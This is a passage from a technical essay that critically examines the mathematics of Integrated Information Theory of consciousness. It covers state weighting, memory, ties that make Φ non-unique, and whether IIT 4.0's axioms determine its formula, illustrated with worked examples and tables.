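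That figure uses equal weights twice. "On" and "off" each get half the weight, and the three detailed states in which the large unit is off share the weight of "off" equally. The detailed state with both gates on therefore has a weight of 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each, whereas all four have 1/4 in the two-unit model. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights for the large unit's states need not mean equal weights for the detailed states.

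The table shows how much depends on the weights. (The figures are hand calculations for the pair as one large unit, using the 2023 formula, and the first matches the published value.)

| What is weighted | φ_s when off | φ_s when on |
|---|---|---|
| The two large states equally | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| The four detailed states equally | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| States by how often they occur | 0.03 | 4.64 |

When left alone, the large unit is on only about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the calculation uses these observed frequencies, staying off carries almost no information because it is expected. Staying on is so unusual that it scores more than four times the maximum the official formula allows for a single two-state unit.

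Barrett and Mediano criticize the formula but defend equal weights as the only option for a theory of this kind, because any other weighting would depend on what some observer knows. They add that a recording can't show everything a system could do, because the system's statistics may change as soon as the recording stops. The argument for observed frequencies is mainly practical. Nobody can set a brain to each of its possible states, but frequencies can be estimated from data if the system's statistics are stable over time. The 2025 study of living neurons used an approach between these two, estimating its transition probabilities only from trials in which the experimenters stimulated the network. Stimulation is a form of intervention, but a handful of stimuli doesn't make all states equally likely.

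The argument about observers is persuasive against using observed frequencies, but it doesn't settle which list of states should have equal weights. In the AND example, weighting the states equally gives 0.79 with one list and 0.36 with another. A defender of IIT can answer that the winning grain determines the list, but each grain has to be scored with its own list before one can win. Part of the difference between two grains' scores therefore comes from a change in what counts as chance.

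### Quantities without limits

Equal weights have no meaning for a quantity with an unbounded range, because their total would be infinite. Barrett and Mediano mention the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no exact absolute limits. Any quantity that follows a bell curve has the same problem.

An equal weighting exists for a quantity with hard limits, as Kleiner and Tull (2020) point out in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*. It still depends on the scale, because values spread evenly between 0 and 1 are no longer evenly spread once squared. For unlimited quantities, they propose a uniform measure such as ordinary length, restricted to a "sufficiently large" neighbourhood of the actual state so that the total stays finite. Someone still has to choose the size of that neighbourhood, and Kleiner and Tull say their definitions aren't satisfying as a general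 definition of IIT.

Dividing the range into a finite number of states would be simpler. Barrett and Mediano reply that the theory would need a principled way to do this, and a proof that the score doesn't grow without limit as the states get finer. In the 2026 review *Integrated information theory*, they and five others still regard that as uncertain. The two-state rule in *Intrinsic units* partly answers the objection. Since units can't acquire more states, a system of n micro units, where n is at least two, can't have a φ_s above n(n − 1) ibits at any grain. But that limit rises with n, so it helps only if the number of micro units is finite.

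Others have rebuilt the mathematics to start from continuous quantities. Esteban, Galadí and colleagues (2018), in *Informational structures*, describe a system by its global attractor, roughly the set of states towards which its dynamics lead. They derive a finite list of states and a transition table from the resting points in that set, so the last part of their method is discrete. The follow-up paper, *Informational Structures and Informational Fields as a Prototype*, removes that step and works with continuous quantities throughout. These proposals show that IIT's requirements can be expressed for continuous systems, but they replace the official formula instead of extending it.

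### Descriptions with memory

The transition table also requires a Markovian description, one without memory. Krohn and Ostwald (2017), in *Computing integrated information*, state this requirement explicitly in their version of IIT 3.0, which also uses the same table at all times. Barrett and Mediano object that many descriptions of real systems are non-Markovian. Researchers have found this kind of memory in the brain at levels from EEG recordings down to currents through single membrane channels. If the next state also depends on earlier ones, the present state alone doesn't determine the next state's probability, so the table can't be filled in without specifying how likely each past is.

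IIT takes a maximum over all grains. Barrett and Mediano conclude that a single grain with memory leaves the result undefined, because the maximum can't be taken if the value for any grain is missing. A theory that chose one grain in advance could avoid this problem by choosing a memoryless one.

Their example is a random walk. A variable S starts at some whole number and moves up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability:

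$$S_{t+1}=S_t+B_t,\qquad B_t=\pm1$$

This description has no memory. Now describe the same variable more coarsely, by a two-state unit X that is on when S is above a threshold θ and off otherwise. To fill in the table for X, one needs the probability that it stays on. If S is at θ + 1, just above the threshold, the next move takes it below half the time. If S is any higher, X is certain to stay on. Therefore

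$$P(X_1=1\mid X_0=1)=1-\tfrac12\,P(S_0=\theta+1\mid S_0>\theta)$$

The last term is the probability that S is just above the threshold, given that it is somewhere above it. Knowing that X is on isn't enough to determine this probability. X's past would help, since a unit that has just switched on must be at θ + 1, while one that has been on for a thousand steps is probably far away. We can't give every position above the threshold equal probability, because S has no upper limit. If only the L nearest positions were possible and all were equally likely, the probability that X stays on would be 1 − 1/(2L). This is 0.5 for one position and 0.95 for ten, and it approaches 1 as L grows. A value of 1 would mean that X never switches off, but a random walk is certain to cross the threshold again eventually.

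One missing entry is not always enough to make the result undefined. X is a single two-state unit, so its φ_s can't exceed 1 ibit whatever the missing probability is. If another grain of the same system scores 1.4, the missing probability can't affect the maximum. Memory makes the result undefined only where a description with memory could still have the highest φ_s. In a brain, however, such descriptions would include many with thousands of units and a high upper limit on φ_s, so the narrower objection is still serious.

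#### Inventing a past

Barrett and Mediano consider a repair of their own, which is to replace the present state with a long history, treat every possible history as equally likely, and check whether the result converges as the history gets longer. They reject it because it fails for non-ergodic systems, in which a single run, however long, need not be representative. They count the random walk as one such system.

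But the repair appears to work for the random walk. S moves by 1 at a time, so any history in which X switches on is enough to tell exactly where S was at that moment. If X has just switched on, it stays on with probability 1/2. If it switched on one step earlier and is still on, S must be at θ + 2, and X is certain to stay on. By hand calculation, the average over all histories, weighted equally, is 1 − ln(4/3), or about 0.71. Only histories with no switch leave the position of S undetermined, and their share halves with every added step.

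The repair does fail for some non-ergodic systems, but Barrett and Mediano illustrated this with one for which it gives an answer. A system with a hidden setting is a better counterexample. Suppose that a unit switches on with probability 0.9 at every step or with probability 0.1 at every step, depending on a setting that never changes. In a long invented history the unit will be on about half the time, so the evidence about the setting keeps changing which value it favours. As the history is extended, the probability that the unit will be on next swings between nearly 0.1 and nearly 0.9 and never settles.

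#### Following whole trajectories

Kleiner and Tull instead suggest fixing one part of the system in its present state, giving the other units every possible state with equal weight, and following the whole system through time. The effect on another part is that part's distribution of states at a later time. For systems with discrete steps, they look one step ahead. For continuous time, they mention several options, including a fixed interval, and prefer the limit as time goes to infinity, where it exists.

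That limit would remove most of what the theory is supposed to measure. In a continuous-time version of the noisy pair, the influence of the starting state fades, so the final distribution is the same wherever the pair began, and integrated information is zero. The same is true of any system whose starting state eventually stops affecting it. A fixed interval would avoid this, but then the time step would have to be chosen again.

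The 2026 review raises a different objection. Giving the other units every present state with equal weight leaves their past unspecified, and if the dynamics have memory, the trajectory depends on that past. Kleiner and Tull assume that a system's state determines its trajectory, which is how physicists usually define a state. But a description that satisfies this assumption has no memory problem, and one that leaves out part of the state, such as X in the random walk, doesn't satisfy it.

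### Could intervention supply the missing probabilities?

IIT's developers could rule out descriptions with memory. This has some logic, since a state that doesn't determine what happens next seems to leave out part of what the system is. But nearly every coarse description has some memory, including those in their own examples. When the pair of AND gates, treated as one unit, has just switched off, one gate is usually still on, and the unit has a 0.30 per cent chance of switching back on at the next step. After a long time off, the chance is about 0.25 per cent. A strict ban would exclude this unit, and probably neurons as well. Allowing a little memory would require a rule about how much.

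Marshall and colleagues take a course that works better, although they don't cite Barrett and Mediano. They define the probabilities at every grain by intervention on the micro units, in four steps:

1. For each large unit, they replace with noise the connections that would let one unit's influence travel through the parts of another, so that no influence counts twice.
2. They apply the micro table repeatedly to get the probability of every sequence of micro states that could follow.
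3. They average over the states of the units outside the system.
4. They set each large unit to "on" or "off" by putting its constituents through every sequence that maps to that state, with equal weight, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each new large state.

This gives a definite number whether or not the large units have memory. For the AND pair, the chance of coming on is 0.28 per cent, the average for the three detailed states that count as off. The recipe also works with the hidden setting. If the setting is a unit outside the system, the recipe uses its actual state for effects, and the probability is 0.9 or 0.1. For the random walk, the recipe needs S to have a limited range. With ten positions above the threshold, X stays on with probability 0.95.

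The original objection was that the theory doesn't specify how likely each past is. *Intrinsic units* now gives a method for determining this, so Barrett and Mediano's argument no longer shows that the formula lacks a value for a system whose finest level is finite and memoryless. The 2026 review cites the preprint of *Intrinsic units* when explaining that the result depends on grain, but it repeats the objection without discussing this method.

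The drawback of this answer is that the table it produces doesn't describe how the large units behave over time. It treats them as memoryless even when they aren't, and it gives equal weight to all sequences, including those that could never occur. If two units, A and B, copy each other perfectly and are read as one large unit over two updates, the sequence in which A is on and B is off twice in a row is impossible, but it gets the same weight as the rest. IIT's developers can accept this, since they already give equal weight to states a system never visits. Someone who thinks a cause has to be something that could have happened will find it harder to accept.

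The recipe also needs a finest level to start from. Marshall and colleagues assume one that is complete, consists of finitely many two-state units, and has no memory. The 2026 review points out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields in continuous time, and that IIT does not justify a discrete foundation. If no such level exists, the whole memory problem returns.

Marshall and colleagues may also have loosened the assumption. They call a fixed table merely convenient and expect the real one to change at every update, under a principle they summarize as "powers become what powers do". Tononi is to develop this principle in later work. If the way the table changes depends on what the system has done, past states matter again, and even the finest units have a kind of memory. The developers could treat the current table as part of the present state, but the formula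 does not yet include it.

So far, the recipe offers little help with brain data. A 2019 review, *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, responded to Barrett and Mediano that researchers can still apply the definition to recordings, and noted that many ad hoc measures get around its limits. But those measures are the practical variants, which often disagree with one another. Applying the official formula to neurons with memory requires the table for whatever lies beneath them. Marshall and colleagues accept that nobody has this table, and that in practice their principles can at most guide the search for likely candidates.

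## What happens when the definition returns more than one answer?

Even with the formula, the model and the present state fixed, the calculation can give several answers. This problem is separate from Barrett and Mediano's objection that IIT's axioms don't single out one formula. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, took the axioms and mathematics of IIT 3.0 as given and found that the definition often allows dozens or even hundreds of values of Φ for one system in one state.

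### How two logic gates get several values

To build its inventory, IIT 3.0 scores every purview, meaning every group of units that could hold the cause or the effect of a given subset, and selects the one with the highest score.

Ties between purviews are a problem in IIT 3.0 because Φ depends on the winning purview's whole probability distribution as well as its score. Φ is an earth mover's distance between the inventories before and after a cut. Tied purviews have the same score but usually different distributions, and the definition doesn't say which to use.

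Hanson and Walker's main example has an AND gate and an OR gate. Each gate reads its own state and the other's, and both are off. The AND gate being off rules out only the earlier state in which both gates were on. The other three states are equally likely, so each gate was off with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. The earth mover's score is therefore 1/6 whether the purview is the AND gate's past or the OR gate's. The two pasts together also score 1/6, because the least damaging way to split them moves a sixth of the probability by one unit.

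So the AND gate has three equally good causes. It also has three equally good effects, and so does the OR gate, which has three equally good causes as well. The two gates taken jointly add nothing to the inventory. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 inventories that fit the definition equally well. The table shows Φ for three of them. (The figures are hand calculations that apply the same preference before and after each cut, wherever there is a tie.)

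| Purview chosen for every cause and effect | Loss when the AND-to-OR line is cut | Loss when the OR-to-AND line is cut | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both gates | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| The other gate | 0.333 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

The first row has a zero because cutting the line from AND to OR changes nothing. If the AND gate's effect is on itself and the OR gate's cause lies in its own past, nothing in the inventory depends on that line. By hand count, 17 of the 81 inventories allow a Φ of zero.

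### Every admissible value

Hanson and Walker wrote PyPhi-Spectrum, an extension of the PyPhi software, to find all the values. Whenever candidates tie, it splits the calculation into branches and follows each one to the end. For every cut, it compares every possible inventory of the intact system with every possible inventory of the cut system. Φ is the smallest loss across the cuts, so a value is admissible if some combination of branches makes it the smallest loss. If one cut could lose 0, 1 or 2 and another 1, 2 or 3, then 0, 1 and 2 are admissible but 3 isn't.

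They applied the program to ten systems, chosen mainly because they were small enough to calculate.

| System | Units | Single value reported | Admissible values | Zero among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photodiode (two units that copy each other) | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | No |
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 0.09 | 83 | Yes |
| Part of the fission yeast cell cycle | 3 | 0.09 | 244 | Yes |
| Four noisy AND gates | 4 | 0.11 | More than one | Yes |
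| Virus and host cell, reduced model | 3 | 0.44 | More than one | No |
| Virus and host cell, full model | 5 | 0.31 | More than one | No |
| Gene regulation network (p53–Mdm2) | 4 | 0.22 | More than one | No |
| Digital counter | 3 | 1.72 | More than one | No |
| Majority, OR and two AND gates | 4 | 0.66 | More than one | No |
| OR, AND and XOR gates | 3 | 1.92 | More than one | No |

The yeast result matters most for published research. Its Φ values range from 0 to 0.83 bits. A 2017 study, co-written by one of the pair, reported only the value 0.09 bits and identified the three units as an integrated subsystem of possible biological importance. With a Φ of zero, the units would not have qualified as an integrated subsystem.

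The count of 83 values for the two gates is open to challenge, because the program allows one choice before a cut and a different one after it. Requiring the same preference throughout would probably leave fewer values. But each row of the first table already follows a single preference, and Φ is still zero in some rows and nonzero in others.

Hanson and Walker also say that the spread of Φ values is often comparable to the full range possible for systems of that size. But in their own figures for two-unit systems, the spread is only about half a bit, while the highest possible Φ is 1.5.

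### Rules that people had already tried

According to Hanson and Walker, researchers had known about the problem since at least 2012 and had proposed four solutions by 2023.

Oizumi and colleagues chose the largest tied purview because it specifies more of the system for the same score. PyPhi follows this rule, and if several of the tied purviews are equally large, it uses the one it evaluated first. The user therefore gets a single number, which may depend on the search order, and no warning that other numbers were equally correct.

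Choosing the largest purview gave a unique, positive value for all ten systems, but this was partly luck. Most of the gates had two inputs, so the tied purviews were usually two single units and the pair of them, and the pair is the largest. For three majority gates that each take input from all three units, the same rule left a range of values.

Krohn and Ostwald argued for choosing the smallest purview instead, on the grounds that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. This rule more often leaves ties between purviews of equal size, such as the two single units in the example above. They also proposed a different formula, which compares the inventory's total score before and after a cut. Tied purviews have equal scores, so the choice between them no longer affects the result. However, the new formula ignores the probability distributions, which are supposed to determine what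 the experience is like. For the AND and OR gates, the total is 5/12 both before and after a cut, so the new Φ is zero.

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, proposed that none of the tied purviews should count. As Hanson and Walker present the argument, it starts from IIT's principle that to exist is to make a difference. If two causes tie, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither makes a difference and neither exists. Moon thought the problem serious enough to shake IIT "to the ground".

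The weak step in this argument is inferring that what is true of each cause is true of all of them together. Removing any one of the AND gate's three tied causes does not lower the gate's score, but removing all three lowers it from 1/6 to 0.

Hanson and Walker also reject Moon's rule because it gives a Φ of zero to the AND and OR gates, which they consider clearly integrated. IIT 4.0 also gives the pair a φ_s of zero, which weakens this objection. While the AND gate is off, it stays off whatever the OR gate does, so cutting the line from OR to AND makes no difference. A hand calculation gives a φ_s of zero in every state the pair can reach. When both gates are off, the OR gate alone is the complex, with a φ_s of 1 ibit, because it keeps its own state.

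### Ties between states in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 calculates φ_s before compiling the inventory, so ties between purviews can no longer affect whether a system counts as conscious. But the new formula selects one cause state and one effect state for the whole system, and the candidates for each can also tie.

In a deterministic system with nothing outside it, effects cannot tie, because the present state has only one successor. Causes often tie, because logic gates often send several states to the same next state. Each of those earlier states leads to the present one with certainty, so they all score the same, and the selected cause is unique only if the present state has a single predecessor.

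When states tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the largest integrated information. They justify this by the principle of maximal existence, which holds that what exists is what exists the most. The rule fits the principle well, but it can't break a tie between states whose integrated information is also equal.

A system of two XOR gates can have two tied causes. Each gate reads both gates and switches on if exactly one of them was on. If both are off now, then one step earlier either both were off or both were on. Every cut damages these two causes equally, so φ_s is 1 ibit with either one. Φ also counts relations, which are overlaps between causes and effects, so it can depend on which cause is selected. The selected effect is that both gates will be off, which overlaps with the cause "both off" and adds a relation, but doesn't overlap with "both on". By hand calculation,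 Φ is twice as large with "both off" as with "both on", provided that the inventory follows the system's choice of cause.

The main text's rule compares only the integrated information of the two states, so it doesn't resolve this tie. Choosing the cause with the larger Φ would extend the same principle. For ties among the states that subsets select, the main text refers to a supplement. Those ties can't change φ_s either, but they can affect the relations, and so the amount and character of the experience.

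### Ties between cuts and between overlapping systems

Albantakis and colleagues also cite maximal existence to support their rule for tied cuts, which selects the cut with the largest loss. This rule always produces a definite φ_s. Cuts that still tie have the same loss, and no later step uses the cut itself.

The justification is weaker for cuts than for states. IIT looks for the minimum cut on the opposite principle, minimal existence. Two tied cuts are also two tests of the same system, not rival candidates for existence. One could just as well take the smaller loss, as Balduzzi and Tononi did. The photodiode (the copying pair from earlier) was the only system with a unique value in IIT 3.0, but in IIT 4.0 its φ_s depends on which of these two rules breaks the tie.

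If several overlapping candidate systems tie for the highest φ_s, the theory passes over all of them and selects the next best candidate that is unique. Albantakis and colleagues state this rule without naming a principle behind it.

Suppose that a unit B sits between A and C, and all three are on. A and C each copy B correctly nine times in ten. B switches on with probability 0.9 if both neighbours were on, 0.5 if only one was, and 0.1 if neither was. (The figures below are hand calculations and consider only sets of these three units.)

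| Candidate | φ_s |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.26 |
| B and C | 0.26 |
| A, B and C | 0.16 |

The pairs AB and BC have equal scores and share B, so neither can be the complex. The complex is instead all three units together, even though their score is lower than either pair's. If the connections between A and B were even slightly more reliable, AB would be the complex and C would no longer belong to any conscious system.

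This is hard to derive from maximal existence, since the selected system exists less, by the theory's own measure, than either of the pairs it displaces. A defender could appeal instead to exclusion, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as the requirement that experience has "unique borders". Two tied pairs don't provide unique borders. That would explain why neither pair qualifies, but not why a lower-scoring set that overlaps both does.

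Hanson and Walker published their analysis in June 2023, four months before the final text of IIT 4.0, and their counts apply only to the older formula. It is unclear whether anyone has since done a similar count for IIT 4.0. Such a count would have to track φ_s and Φ separately, because a tie can change one without changing the other.

### Does noise remove the problem?

A tie requires two numbers to be exactly equal. That happens easily when identical gates follow simple rules, as in digital hardware, but it would be a coincidence in a system whose units all differ.

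Hanson and Walker expect ties to become more common in larger systems, because larger systems have more purviews. They estimate that a deterministic system with *n* states has *n*! purviews but at most *n*² probability distributions, so some purviews must share a score. Both numbers seem to be wrong. For two on–off units, which have four states, these formulas give 24 purviews and 16 distributions. But there are only three purviews (each unit and the pair), and 35 ways to divide the probability among four states in steps of a quarter. The argument therefore doesn't show that large systems must have ties, although symmetry can still produce them at any size.

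Ties can remain in a noisy system. Each of the four AND gates in Hanson and Walker's table switches on with certainty if both its inputs were on, and with a probability of about 0.3 otherwise. Both zero and positive values are admissible for this system because the gates are equally noisy, which preserves the symmetry between them. Unequal noise would normally break the ties.

But even when a tie is broken, the result can be very sensitive to tiny differences. Suppose that, once in a million steps, the AND and OR gates each ignore their own previous state and replace it with a coin toss. Every search for a gate's cause or effect then selects the other gate by a tiny margin, and Φ in IIT 3.0 is about 0.18. If each gate instead ignores the other gate's state once in a million steps, every search selects the gate's own state, and Φ is almost zero. Φ has a unique value in both versions, but someone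 watching the gates could not easily tell which version they were seeing.

IIT 4.0 avoids this jump, since φ_s is close to zero in both versions, but not the one in the chain of three units, where an equally small change decides whether C is part of the complex. The revision by Mayner and colleagues gives fully deterministic systems a φ_s of zero whichever tied state or cut is chosen, so ties don't affect φ_s in those systems. Ties can still occur in noisy systems with identical parts.

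## Do the theory's axioms single out the choices made in IIT 4.0?

A rule for ties makes the result definite, but another rule would often give a different, equally definite result. The same is true of most other steps in the calculation. Barrett and Mediano judge all these steps by whether another formula would fit the axioms equally well, since they hold that none should if consciousness is identical to what the formula measures.

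### Why an identity claim needs a unique formula

According to IIT, consciousness is a fundamental property of physical systems, like mass or charge, and doesn't depend on who observes it, so two formulas that give different amounts for the same system can't both correctly measure its consciousness. If both formulas fit the axioms, the axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Some differences between formulas are harmless. Doubling every value would only change the unit of measurement. Squaring every system's φ_s would leave the complexes unchanged, because exclusion uses only the order of the values. A rival formula is a problem for IIT if it changes which systems count as conscious, how much consciousness they have relative to one another, or what structure their experiences have.

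IIT's identity could be true even if the axioms don't single out its formula, just as water is H₂O even though chemists discovered this by experiment rather than by deriving it from axioms. But then evidence would have to favour the official formula over its rivals, and nobody has calculated φ_s or Φ for a real brain.

The standard would be far too strict for an index that only has to be useful. The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* gives the example of gross domestic product, which economists use as a stand-in for living standards although no exact formula connects the two. In consciousness research, the perturbational complexity index measures the variety in the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and clinicians use it to assess patients with brain injuries. If another index sorted the same patients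 equally well, that would not be a reason to reject either one.

IIT's developers accept the strict standard. Albantakis and colleagues write that the physical formulation of consciousness "should be unique", and they describe IIT 4.0 as the first version that aims to use only measures that uniquely satisfy the postulates, which restate the axioms as requirements on physical systems. In their preprint, they also list ways IIT could turn out to be wrong, including that the translation of axioms into postulates might not be "sound and unique".

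### From the axioms to the formula

Albantakis and colleagues get from the axioms to a formula in two steps. They restate the axioms as postulates, then express the postulates in mathematics. They call both steps inferences to a good explanation, and they judge an explanation by its scope, precision, coherence, simplicity and testability.

Neither step is a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates this with the axiom that experience exists. The matching postulate requires a conscious system to have causes and effects within itself. Epiphenomenalists, who believe that conscious states exist and have causes but no effects, can accept the axiom and reject the postulate without contradicting themselves.

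The postulate also requires a thing to have both the power to act on something and the power to be acted upon. In Plato's *Sophist*, either power is enough for a thing to be real. Albantakis and colleagues cite this passage as a forerunner of their own view, but they point out the difference. If the postulate required only one power, it would be more natural to take the greater of a system's cause and effect values than the lesser.

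An inference of this kind can support a formula, but it can't rule out that another formula would explain the axioms just as well. Ruling that out takes a proof from exact premises. The theorem for the intrinsic difference starts from three exact mathematical properties, but Albantakis and colleagues claim only that these properties "align with the postulates", not that they follow from them.

### What exists the most, and the least it exists

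For most of the other steps, Albantakis and colleagues rely on two principles about requirements for existence: maximal existence (what exists is what exists the most) and minimal existence (nothing exists more than the least it exists). The table shows which steps each principle supports.

| Step | Principle | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the system's cause state and effect state | Maximal | Intrinsic information |
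| Deciding which units make up the complex | Maximal | φ_s |
| Finding the grain | Maximal | φ_s of the complex |
| Finding the units on which a subset has its cause or effect | Maximal | Integrated information of that cause or effect |
| Finding the minimum partition | Minimal | Loss per possible connection |
| Combining cause and effect | Minimal | Value on each side |
| Scoring a relation | Minimal | Share that each distinction contributes |
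| Settling ties that remain between states | Maximal | Φ |

The last row, which comes from an appendix to the preprint, settles the tie between the two causes of the XOR gates by selecting "both off", which gives the larger Φ. If a tie remains, the appendix asserts that the tied structures would generally be identical from the system's point of view. For overlapping systems that tie for the highest φ_s, it uses the exclusion postulate rather than either principle.

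Neither principle follows from the axioms, and Albantakis and colleagues don't claim that either does. They offer both as good explanations, and the division of roles between them makes sense. The theory usually takes the maximum to choose between rivals for the same place, such as two overlapping sets of units. It takes the minimum where several conditions must all hold, since a system has to survive every cut and must have both a cause and an effect.

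#### Does exclusion lead to the maximum?

According to the exclusion axiom, an experience is definite, meaning that it includes certain contents, neither more nor less. This supports having one border, but it doesn't determine where the border falls. Albantakis and colleagues ask "But which one?" and appeal to the principle of maximal existence to answer.

A rule that chose the largest set with a φ_s above zero could also give a definite border. In the example with three units, it would select all three instead of the pair aB. There is a convincing objection to this rule: two people in conversation affect each other, so they would merge into a single conscious system unless their joint φ_s were exactly zero. But this objection comes from what we already believe about people, not from the axiom.

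The principle also leaves open how to measure existence. In the table, the rows that use the maximum apply it to four different quantities. In one of the published examples, four units have a φ_s of 0.27 and form the complex, while the full set of six has 0.15. If Φ were the measure of existence, the result could easily be different, because four units can have at most 32,767 relations and six can have about nine quintillion. To set the grain, Albantakis and colleagues choose the units that maximize the existence of the complex, even if other groupings would have a stronger claim to existence on their own. That choice fits the aim of explaining one whole experience, but no one could have predicted it from the principle alone.

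Some critics object to the exclusion axiom itself. The 2026 review calls it a reasonable assumption, but arguably the only axiom that isn't obvious from introspection. This seems right, because a person who introspects has access to only one experience and would not notice a second one that shared some of the same neurons. The review also discusses a different objection, from the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch. Under exclusion, whether a system is conscious can depend on what surrounds it, since a larger system that contains it and has a higher φ_s would be conscious in its place. Mørch argued that this contradicts the axiom that experience exists for itself. The review replies that this axiom only requires consciousness to be independent of any outside observer's point of view, and that surrounding matter can affect a system without observing it.

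Other objections concern the search for a maximum over grains. Citing a 2018 paper on IIT's axioms by the philosopher Tim Bayne, Barrett and Mediano call it debatable that a system's consciousness should depend on whichever scale gives the highest value at that moment. The 2026 review also mentions a 2022 argument by Singhal and colleagues that a single time step misses how shorter stretches of experience are nested inside longer ones. They suggest that IIT may need more axioms to account for this nesting. Albantakis and colleagues consider their list complete, and they leave out time because an experience without any sense of time is conceivable. But a property that only some experiences have still needs an explanation, and a rule that allows only one time step could make it harder to give one.

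#### Does integration lead to the minimum?

According to the integration axiom, an experience is a single whole. This supports the yes-or-no condition that a system counts as one thing only if every cut makes a difference to it, but the axiom doesn't determine how to turn that condition into a quantity.

Suppose system X has a cause value of 1.0 and an effect value of 0.3, while an overlapping system Y has 0.5 for both. If we take the lesser value, Y scores higher, at 0.5 to X's 0.3. The geometric mean (the square root of the two values' product) is also zero whenever either value is zero, so it meets the same yes-or-no condition. But it ranks X higher, at 0.55 to Y's 0.50. The principle of minimal existence requires the lesser value, so it adds something that the axiom doesn't contain.

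IIT 4.0 doesn't follow the principle consistently either. The ring of four noisy units discussed earlier has a φ_s of 0.339, but one way of cutting it loses only 0.131, so by the principle its φ_s should be no higher than 0.131. If the least existence is instead judged relative to the size of the cut, as it is when the theory chooses the minimum partition, then the reported value should be relative too.

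### How strong is the support for each choice?

Some of the main choices in IIT 4.0 are supported by a proof from stated premises, and others by an argument from a principle. The rest have no argument showing that they are the only possible choices.

| Choice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic difference, as a comparison with chance | Proof | A theorem derives it from three properties, though these go beyond the axioms |
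| Highest-scoring state, system and grain | Principle | Maximal existence |
| Weakest cut, and the lesser of cause and effect | Principle | Minimal existence |
| Cuts with a direction | Principle | A part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it |
| Equal weight for every state | Principle | The result must not depend on an observer |
| Size factor for cuts | No argument for uniqueness | A proof shows that it equals the largest possible loss, but not that one must divide by this |
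| Even spread of a distinction's value in relations | No argument for uniqueness | Albantakis and colleagues state it as an assumption |
| Φ as a sum | No argument for uniqueness | They define it this way without ruling out other totals |

Only one choice, the measure, has a proof of uniqueness, and that proof doesn't cover every way IIT 4.0 uses the measure. Albantakis and colleagues don't derive the size factor from an axiom or from either of the two principles.

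#### The equal prior

The argument for equal weights is that they don't depend on an observer, and it is better than the argument for the size factor. Barrett and Mediano even consider equal weights the only option.

This goes too far, because some other weightings don't require an observer. Many transition probability matrices determine how often the system will visit each state in the long run. For the pair of noisy AND gates, the matrix alone shows that both gates will be on about 2.5 per cent of the time. But long-run frequencies wouldn't work for every system. Two units that copy each other perfectly never leave the pattern they start in, so their matrix doesn't determine a single set of frequencies.

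Another possibility is the weighting under which the present state carries the most information about the next one, which engineers use to define the capacity of a communication channel. Every finite matrix has at least one such weighting, and a defender could cite maximal existence in its favour. So independence from observers doesn't single out equal weights, though they are simpler and treat all states alike, which may be reason enough to prefer them.

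#### The sum that gives Φ

Albantakis and colleagues score each relation that goes into Φ by assuming that each distinction's value is spread evenly over the units in its cause and effect. Suppose one distinction has a φ_d of 0.6 over three units, another has 0.5 over two, and they overlap on one unit. Their shares in that unit are 0.2 and 0.25, and the relation's φ_r is the smaller share, 0.2. If 0.4 of the first distinction's 0.6 depended on the shared unit, the smaller share would be 0.25. The preprint notes that an earlier account scored relations differently, by replacing interactions between units with noise.

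Most of a system's Φ can come from its relations. Albantakis and colleagues report a Φ of 7.65 for a one-way ring of six noisy copying units and 11,452 for a six-unit lattice with more varied connections. By hand calculation, the ring's six distinctions contribute 5.74 of its 7.65. The lattice has 27 distinctions, each contributing at most 6, so together they contribute at most 162. More than 98 per cent of the lattice's Φ must therefore come from its more than 1.5 million relations. The lattice has about 1,500 times the ring's Φ, but it would have at most about 28 times as much if only distinctions counted.

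The composition axiom gives some reason to include relations, because it holds that experience consists of distinctions and the relations between them. It doesn't determine how much a relation should count compared with a distinction, or whether the quantity of consciousness should be a sum at all. The 2026 review finds it unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures, and suggests replacing Φ with several quantities, such as its average over a period, how much the structure varies over that period, and how complex the structure is. The review doesn't dispute the axioms, so people who accept the same axioms can disagree about what the final number should be.

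### Revision from the same starting point

Albantakis and colleagues describe IIT as a theory whose core has stayed the same while its mathematics has become more accurate. This is the natural reply to critics who note how often the formula has changed. Scientists routinely revise their equations, and an early mistake in applying an axiom doesn't show that the axiom allows two answers.

Some of the changes fit this description. IIT 2.0 counted only causes, which conflicts with the postulate that a conscious system must have both causes and effects. Someone who accepts that postulate has a reason to reject the older formula.

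In other cases, the developers used the same idea to support different rules. In 2021, Barbosa and colleagues let a mechanism's effect be a state that it made less probable, because lowering a state's probability also makes a difference. A year later, the preprint of IIT 4.0 allowed only states that the mechanism makes more probable, and cited the postulate that to exist is to take and make a difference. The rule for units outside the system changed in a similar way. According to the preprint, the system's own perspective requires treating those units as "fixed background conditions". The published version drops the word "fixed" from this sentence to match its new rule for causes.

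Some changes have also brought back older choices. According to the preprint's comparison of versions, IIT 1.0 required both causes and effects, IIT 2.0 dropped effects, and IIT 3.0 restored them. The size factor for cuts also disappeared in IIT 3.0 and came back in a different form in IIT 4.0. The developers may have had good reasons for each change, but this history is easier to explain if the axioms allow several formulas than if they determine one.

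Treating the formula as a revisable best explanation is a reasonable defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the formula is unique. Physicists can usually choose between rival equations by measuring something, but no one can measure IIT's official quantities in a real system. The 2026 review leaves open whether a well-defined version compatible with modern physics is possible. It adds that anyone who found one would still have to prove that no other version fits the axioms.

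### Strong and weak IIT

One way to avoid this problem is to give up the identity claim. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues distinguished strong IIT from weak IIT. The 2026 review, which they all co-wrote, describes strong IIT as the claim that, in every physical system, experiences are identical to the structures that the theory defines. Weak IIT looks for measures of information that go along with particular aspects of consciousness and help explain them, within specific experimental settings.

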